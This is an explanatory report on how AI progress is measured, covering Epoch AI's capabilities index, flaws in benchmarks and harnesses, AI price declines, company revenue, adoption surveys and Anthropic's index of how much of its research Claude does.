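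METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the results. But a count of zero useful designs doesn't show how close the models came to producing one or how fast they are improving.

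## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the short life of benchmarks

METR ran short of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and most benchmarks have the same problem sooner. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. A test that saturates after two years can't show whether progress sped up over ten years.

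FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, lasted 14 months as a benchmark. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported on the day of the model's release.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after an audit fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to a collection of its posts titled *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections explain very little of the rise, because even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right in July 2025, the best score on the rest would have been under 9%.

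A model released after Astra can gain at most 2.4 percentage points on this test, however much better it is. The test is also nearly useless for comparing the models of 2023, since almost all of them would have scored close to zero.

### Joining tests that different models took

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short-lived tests into one long series. Anson Ho had also led the 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models. The new method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

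expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function from METR's formula, with a benchmark's difficulty in place of the length of a task. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. Solving the formula for the distance between model and benchmark gives

C − D = ln(p/(1 − p)) / α

where p is the score. Suppose three models took two tests, both with a slope of 0.1:

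| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | Not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | Not taken | 73% |

The old model's capability equals the difficulty of the easy test. The middle model is ln(0.88/0.12)/0.1, or about 20 points, above the easy test and 20 points below the hard one, so the two tests are 40 points apart. The new model is about 10 points above the hard test and therefore 50 points more capable than the old model, even though the two never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the old model would have scored about 2% on the hard test and the new model about 99% on the easy one.

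Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that together best fit all the scores. The calculation did not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability it produced was not built in.

The comparison is only as reliable as the links between tests, and a nearly saturated test provides a weak link. A few mislabelled answers could raise the middle model's score on the easy test from 97% to 98%, which would widen the gap between the old and new models by four points. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

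### What a point on the scale means

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the expected scores, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Researchers therefore have to choose where zero is and how large a point is. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes and updates, instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

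Percentage differences on such a scale are meaningless. The same gap puts GPT-5 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI but 46% above it on the paper's scale. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between these two models, which came out 14 months apart. The ECI also has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

Whether two equal gaps in scores represent equal progress depends on the assumed curve. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another without changing the order of the models, and this could change whether progress appears to have doubled its pace. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both measures give a lot of weight to skills that developers have worked hard to improve.

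The slopes help explain why some benchmarks last longer than others. A benchmark has a steep slope if its problems are similar in difficulty, because a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them. Epoch AI gives the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems, a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

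At the same pace, the best models gained about 16 points while their FrontierMath Tier 4 score rose from 5% to 97.6%. The formula would need a slope of 0.4, twice ARC-AGI's, to produce that rise. Either the problems were unusually similar in difficulty or, more likely, models improved faster at mathematics than in general.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

These scores come from Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026:

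| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Later that month Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. By mid-November two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

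Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, a rate of 15 points a year, so there is little sign of a further speed-up in the first half of 2026. If the trend continues, the best score will be about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

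### Testing for a break in 2024

The larger change came earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on release. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 17 records, then two lines that meet at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

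A broken line always fits at least as well as a single line, so a fair comparison has to penalise its extra flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for each quantity the fit can adjust, and a lower value is better. The AIC was 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the broken line, which makes the evidence for the broken line e^((48.8 − 43.6)/2), or 13.5, times as strong as the evidence for the single line. A stricter criterion gave a ratio of 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the records at random 2,000 times, the broken line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples. But the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

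The comparison is weakest for the period before the break, which has only six of the 17 records and no steady trend. The best score rose by 14.6 points between December 2021 and March 2022, from DeepMind's Gopher to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It then rose by 7.2 points in the year to GPT-4 and by only 0.8 in the year after that. The trend looks like a long pause followed by rapid growth if it starts with GPT-4, but it may look like a return to an earlier pace if it starts with Gopher. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and the interval for Gopher's score runs from 82 to 110.

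Ho and colleagues had found a nearly identical break, also in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. This hardly counts as separate confirmation, because the ECI uses much the same data and method. When they tested their method on simulated data in which capabilities began to improve twice as fast, it usually detected the change within two or three months. When the pace stayed the same, it still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would therefore raise the probability of one from 50% to only 72%. The 1.95-fold increase in the real data fell just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues required for a positive result.

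Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later applied a more demanding test. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. Each curve was fitted only to earlier data and then checked against the following months, which guards against choosing a curve that fits the past but predicts poorly. On the first three measures, a straight line did worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. The best fit used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, though that index includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

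### New methods, more money or the choice of tests

The timing seems to count against the idea that reasoning models caused the break. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's best estimate of when the break occurred. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for METR's series, where it dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024.

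The fitting method can explain the gap. Two lines that have to meet can't show a sudden jump, so if capability jumped in September, the fitted line has to steepen earlier to reach the later scores. In Epoch AI's separate trends, reasoning models were 4.7 points ahead of other models in September 2024 and gained on them by 7.8 points a year. If extended backwards, the two lines meet 0.6 years earlier (4.7/7.8), in February 2024. A jump in September would therefore look like a bend near the start of the year.

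Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because progress also sped up among models without it. Their top score rose 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the 11 months to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for these models averages a very slow period and a fast one. Developers made several changes within a few months, including using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, and Epoch AI can't separate their effects.

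More money for larger training runs is a less likely cause. Ho and colleagues model capability as

C = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. Under this formula, steady fivefold growth in compute each year produces a straight line. On the paper's scale, k averaged 0.168 and the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 at the break. For compute alone to supply the extra 0.337, its yearly growth would have had to become e^(0.337/0.168), or 7.4, times as large, which means 37-fold growth instead of fivefold. The estimate of k is rough, but even the highest value in the paper requires 27-fold growth, and published estimates of training compute show nothing of the kind. Money may still have mattered in ways these estimates miss, for example by paying for experiments.

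The choice of tests probably matters more. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. This makes it easy to reward a model for correct work, and developers have deliberately trained for it. WeirdML also involves programming, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers have not focused on in training. New training methods could have greatly sped up progress on work that computers can check, and much less on other work. An index made up mostly of checkable work would then overstate the acceleration in AI as a whole.

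None of these explanations supports Hall, because the break, like the one in METR's series, came long after companies took the lead. The ECI also can't cover the academic phase, because linking tests requires models that have been run on both older and newer ones. If the 2024 acceleration is real, the pace can change a great deal while the same kind of organisation does the research, which is a reason for caution about attributing any earlier change to the arrival of companies.

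### Faulty problems and familiar ones

SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the best-known programming benchmarks, measures how well models fix real software faults, using test programs to check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, the 27.6% that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had test programs that rejected correct solutions, the news site The Decoder reported. That is about 82 problems, so a model that fixed every fault correctly could score as low as 84%.

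OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This contamination instead raises scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems by itself but has seen a fifth of the test and remembers the answers. It will score 20% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the extra eight percentage points look like 3.5 points of capability, or three months of progress at the recent rate.

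Faulty problems and contamination can distort a trend because neither error is likely to stay constant. Faulty problems lower the best models' scores most, because weaker models would have failed many of those problems anyway, and this makes recent progress look too slow. Contamination tends to grow as people discuss a test's problems online and those discussions end up in training data, which makes progress look too fast. Nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out.

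The ECI includes SWE-bench Verified, although Epoch AI itself rated it as flawed in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including both the old and the corrected versions of FrontierMath. Keeping the old versions helps the index compare newer models with ones that nobody will test again, but it also keeps the old errors. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the method, which in effect counts a benchmark twice if someone splits it into two similar halves.

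### One model, two scores

A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments whose rules the model has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The foundation published both results on the same day, so none of the difference reflects progress over time.

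OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, argues that this may be the fairer test of a product that normally keeps its reasoning from one step to the next. But it points out that OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The lower score is more useful for measuring pace because the foundation can test other models in the same way. However, even a standard harness becomes less neutral over time if developers train new models to rely on features it lacks.

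ARC-AGI-3 is not among the ECI's benchmarks, but the index has the same problem on a smaller scale. Many of its scores come from outside sources that don't use the same harness for every model. On the ARC-AGI test with a slope of 0.21, a harness that raised a model's score from 48% to 72% would make the model look five ECI points more capable, or about four months of progress. Averaging over many tests reduces such errors, unless harnesses improve on most of the tests at once. The index then counts gains from the software around the models as gains in the models themselves. Epoch AI lists like-for-like testing among the improvements still to be made.

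### Who runs the tests and pays for them

Epoch AI runs some of the ECI's tests itself, including FrontierMath, with a consistent set-up. Google DeepMind paid for the research behind the index and employed two of the research paper's five authors, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as an independent product. The paper's code is public and the method estimates each test's difficulty from the scores, so the calculation leaves little room to favour a particular developer.

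The choice of benchmarks also affects where models land on the index. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Adding more image tests would therefore move Gemini up the index and Claude down, even if neither changed.

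Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. A combined index can stay useful after any one of its benchmarks is saturated, but only as long as someone keeps producing harder ones.

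In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The ECI can show that these two models are well ahead of GPT-5, but no point on its scale marks the level at which a model can do an employee's job.

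## Prices, revenue and use

Companies sell access to their models, which produces data on prices, sales and users that the academic phase lacked. Software developers usually pay by the token, and posted prices for language models go back to 2021. These prices show how quickly AI has become cheaper since then, but not whether progress was slower in the academic phase.

### The price of a fixed score

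Companies seldom change a model's price once it is on sale, and most improvements come in new models, so Epoch AI tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 64.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each later model in the table did at least as well for less money. The prices assume that a model reads three input tokens for every output token it writes.

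| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 20.00 |
| 6 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.00 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | 0.75 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 |
| 3 October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.07 |

The price fell 286-fold in 673 days, so the annual factor is

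(20/0.07)^(365/673) ≈ 21

At that rate the price halves every 2.7 months. But much of the fall came in the first three months, so starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 lowers the factor to about 8. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the prices, which depends less on the two end points and gives a factor of roughly 16 here.

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, across six benchmarks and many score levels. The highest rates come from short periods of data. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12. A line fitted to those prices gives a rate of about 900-fold a year.

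When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards, the median rate of price decline rose to 200. Rates also rose for scores that models had reached before 2024, so short records don't fully explain the increase. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines might not last.

### Why other estimates are lower

The cost of completing a task depends on how many tokens a model writes as well as the price per token. Reasoning models tend to write many more tokens than others, and a model with half the price per token costs three times as much to use if it writes six times as many. Epoch AI left reasoning models out for this reason.

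Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead multiplied each model's token prices by the tokens it used on a benchmark. Gundlach had also led the experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs. The new study fitted

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ · t

where s is the benchmark score and t is time in years, so β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. Among models that offered the best score for their cost, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

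Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting tokens, using more models and starting in April 2024, after the first round of price cuts. Counting tokens may not be the main reason. When Epoch AI compared the two methods on six of its own trends, the largest change was from 400-fold a year to 200-fold.

On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Any single figure for how fast AI prices are falling therefore also depends partly on which scores it includes.

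Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the whole market instead of its cheapest edge, using 21,024 posted prices. A matched-model index compares each model's price with its own price the month before. By that method, prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A hedonic index also takes account of improvements in quality:

ln(price) = α + β · θ + δ_t

Here θ is a model's capability, which Zhu estimated from benchmark scores much as the ECI does, and δ_t is each month's effect on prices at a given capability. This index fell 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from companies selling better models at similar prices.

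The use of a market average explains only part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 50-fold. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models better than the January 2025 median fell just 37% a year. Timing probably explains some of the rest. Half the index's decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

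The capability scale adds more uncertainty. Zhu found signs that models might have seen six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them and lowered the estimated decline to about 30% a year. The ECI has the same weakness.

It is unclear from Zhu's data whether the price per completed task is rising or falling. One version of the index, starting in April 2025, rises 36% a year. Another, starting in September 2025, more than doubles each year, and a third, starting in March 2026, falls 38% a year. The versions also differ in method, and all their intervals include both rises and falls. The token counts come from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu withdrew a claim about the price per task made in an earlier version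 of the paper.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing tasks at a given level has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. They looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. Zhu's figures can't be used to test this estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest options. In September 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter said that AI was getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. A 13-fold fall is a drop of 92% a year, while the price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year.

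| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Late 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest price per token at a given score | 50× (range 9–900) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Since 2023 | Cheapest way to complete tasks at a given level | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5–12× |
| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | Average price per token at a given capability | 1.7× |
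| Zhu, matched-model | January 2025 to July 2026 | Each model's own price per token | 1.1× |

### Rising costs at the frontier

The cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, even as the price of reaching a fixed score fell. Ben Cottier, who worked on Epoch AI's price study, explained this difference in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Reasoning models do better the more their users spend on running them. If prices fall tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much.

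Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore reflects higher spending. Among the models with the best score for their cost, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast when the regression held cost fixed. The reduction was smaller in mathematics and programming. Neither METR's time horizon nor the ECI holds cost fixed, so both can rise because someone spent more on the same kind of model.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that cost per task has risen because models complete longer tasks. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks at their 50% time horizon, and that this share hasn't grown. If models' time horizon and cost per task both rise sevenfold, using them to do an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before. This is a good explanation for METR's tasks but not for GPQA Diamond, where the questions stayed the same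 and the cost of answering them with the best models rose.

The extra cost may be hard to avoid when an ability is new. In a reply to Toby Ord, Epoch AI agreed that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. Epoch AI also thought this training had probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

### Better technology or thinner margins

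The price of using an AI model can fall because the model needs less computing, because chips are cheaper or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Only the first is progress in AI itself. AI companies may also be selling below cost, as many solar manufacturers seem to have done in 2012.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the three by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The table gives the yearly fall in cost for the models with the best score for their cost. The third row is the first row divided by the second, and the last row is the second divided by the fourth.

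| | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Left for competition and margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Left for better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The hardware figure assumes that costs fall 30% a year, but the source that Gundlach and colleagues cite reports that performance per dollar rises 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 to reflect this would leave a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% a year would leave 3.1, so the choice makes little difference.

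The result is close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this agreement as evidence that the two kinds of efficiency improve at similar rates. It gives the price-based estimate half the weight in its combined figure, but notes that this estimate is much lower than other measures of efficiency.

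The separation is still rough. The interval for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond runs from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold, which easily includes the figure for all models. When Gundlach and colleagues included open-weight models that weren't the best value, the decline shrank to 1.2-fold a year. Better algorithms probably account for a large part of the fall in prices, but these data don't show how large.

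Subsidies are harder to detect. The Information, a technology news site, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as burning tremendous amounts of cash. That doesn't prove they sell tokens below cost, since they also spend heavily on developing new models. Zhu's data have the opposite problem, because posted prices don't include the discounts that large customers often negotiate.

### Revenue run rates

A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. These figures imply that OpenAI's run rate doubled about every 7.4 months, and that Anthropic's doubled every 3.8 months in 2025. Technology companies with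 more than $1 billion in revenue rarely double it in a year.

A growing company's revenue over the past year is lower than its latest annual run rate. If OpenAI's run rate grew at a constant percentage rate from $13 billion to $40 billion over the year, it took in (40 − 13)/ln(40/13), or about $24 billion.

The figures also vary in reliability. Epoch AI builds its revenue series from company disclosures and reports in outlets such as The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters, and those reports often rely on unnamed sources. A company's own statement is more direct evidence, but the company chooses when to make it and has more reason to do so after a good month. Unreliable figures matter most over short periods, when one inflated figure can look like a change of pace.

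SaaStr, a trade blog for software companies, reports that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud providers as its revenue, while OpenAI treats such sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 and the provider keeps $20, one company could report $100 and the other $80. Such a difference distorts comparisons between the companies more than it distorts either company's growth rate, as long as the share of sales made through cloud providers stays the same.

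Extrapolating revenue is risky even over a few months. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, and that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. It cautioned that growth this fast often slows, and noted that Anthropic's had already dropped to sevenfold a year since July 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate then tripled in one quarter, which would be an 81-fold increase if sustained for a year. SaaStr reports that Anthropic did pass OpenAI.

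Investment is an even weaker measure of what AI can do now, because it depends on what companies expect to earn later. According to SaaStr, OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on compute in 2028 and lose $85 billion that year. Anthropic's training costs are projected to peak at around $30 billion in the same period. These projections fit Hall's expectation of a flood of money, but they can't show whether the money speeds up research.

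### Whether revenue tracks capability

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) argues that revenue and usage show how AI is already affecting the world. Revenue has advantages over a benchmark because it has no maximum and customers try the models on their own messy work instead of on tasks that a computer can grade. A company may climb a leaderboard by training its model to pass a popular test, but customers can stop paying if the model doesn't help them.

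The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes revenue in its forecasts. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, gives a fictional company's revenue along with its models' abilities, so that readers can compare both with what happens.

If OpenAI's run rate kept growing as it did in the year to August 2026, it would reach about $30 trillion, the present size of the US economy, in just under six years. Customers would hardly pay that much unless AI could do a large share of all paid work. Either growth slows well before then or AI becomes that capable, and forecasters can't tell which to expect from the revenue trend alone.

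The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is evidence against a close link between revenue and capability. Their newest models shared the top of the ECI in November 2026, but Anthropic's revenue had grown about three times as fast after each company reached $1 billion. The Information reports that OpenAI earns nearly all its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, while Anthropic earns most of its revenue from developers. Capability could still explain the difference in growth if models have improved most at programming, since the company that sells to developers should then grow fastest. That is plausible, but revenue would then measure one valuable skill rather than overall capability.

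Falling prices also complicate the link. If the price of a given level of performance falls to a fifth in a year and revenue triples, customers are buying 15 times as much. Revenue can also rise without technical improvement, just as hypertext spread in the 1990s when more people got internet access. The two companies had hardly any revenue in 2022, after a decade in which AI had improved enormously at recognising images and speech. Revenue is useful for checking whether buyers value gains on benchmarks, but it is a poor way to date a change in the pace of research.

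### Counting the firms that use AI

Changing a survey's questions partway through can make AI use by firms appear to grow when it hasn't. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about using AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking about using AI in any business function, which also includes work such as marketing and bookkeeping.

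Suppose 10% of firms use AI in production and another 6% use it only for other work. When the question changed at the end of 2025, the published share would jump from 10% to 16% even if no firm had changed its use of AI. Growth rates are therefore meaningful only when calculated from answers to the same version of the question.

Zhu had the same problem with prices. The first version of his index ended in August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped sharply that month, although the median price change for models listed in both July and August was zero. Including August raises the estimated decline from 40% a year to 52%, so Zhu now ends the series in July.

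Even when the survey question doesn't change, a firm counts the same whether one employee tries a chatbot or the whole firm depends on it. The share of firms using AI can therefore level off while use within them keeps growing.

### From more code to more software

AI use is also different from finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by combining their public activity with records of when they used AI tools. In a matched event study, researchers compare how people's output changes after they adopt a tool with how it changes for similar people over the same period.

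The main measure of activity was the number of commits, the batches of changes that programmers save. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

The gains from AI tools shrank as the work got closer to users. MIT Sloan reports that developers with the tools started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than those without. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) instead reports 741% more code and 20% more releases for the same study. The 741% figure probably measures lines of code, which would make the gap between activity and output look even wider.

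Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still have to do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A low elasticity means that more of one can't easily replace the other. In a standard formula with that elasticity and equal weights, output is

Y = (½ · X^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code written and H is human work such as reviewing and testing, both starting at 1. Raising X to 2.8, which is an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26% if people did no more reviewing and testing than before. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases.

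This is a reason not to measure the pace of AI by activity, including how much of their own code AI companies write with AI. Counting releases is also imperfect, because a developer might use the extra code to make each release larger or more reliable. Teams may also need time to reorganise their reviewing and testing around the new tools.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen moderately, but total app use had not increased. People have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps were getting better.

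## Companies' own measures and unreleased models

Demirer and colleagues could compare code with finished apps because outsiders can see both. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can make the same comparison for AI research, where better tools would affect the pace of AI most directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

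The companies have a stake in how that evidence looks. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing what could be the biggest stock market flotation ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A high figure for AI-led research may impress investors but worry regulators, so it isn't clear whether a company would want to overstate or understate it.

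### Work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. It rates tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction, explains Raj, in *AI is now building AI*. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution and deploy it, all without a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

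By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the share of its internal AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level, so Anthropic's own product was rating itself.

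Anthropic checked these ratings against its staff's. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports that the two agreed exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude probably didn't inflate the ratings wildly, but people clearly find the levels hard to apply. Agreement within one level is weak reassurance because a single level separates "collaborates" from "leads". At least 64% of the work was at AL3, and moving a tenth of that work up one level would raise the headline figure from 26% to 32%.

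Claude led under 1% of the work in February, then 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26% in the months from March to August. From March, the share doubled about once a month, which can't continue because two more doublings would take it to 104%. A share like this can also jump while ability improves gradually. Suppose Claude could do 70% of a typical task by itself in February and 85% in August, and raters call a task AI-led if Claude does at least 80% of it. Most tasks would become AI-led in those six months, although Claude's contribution to each had grown by only about a fifth.

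### Code shares and a research intern

Other company figures count different things:

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | Research and development work that Claude leads |
| Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Code added to the company's software that Claude wrote |
| Google | 50%, 2026 | New code that AI generated |
| OpenAI | 3.1 to 1, August 2026 | Agents' running time compared with researchers' working time |
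| OpenAI | "Automated research intern", September 2026 | Ability to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction |

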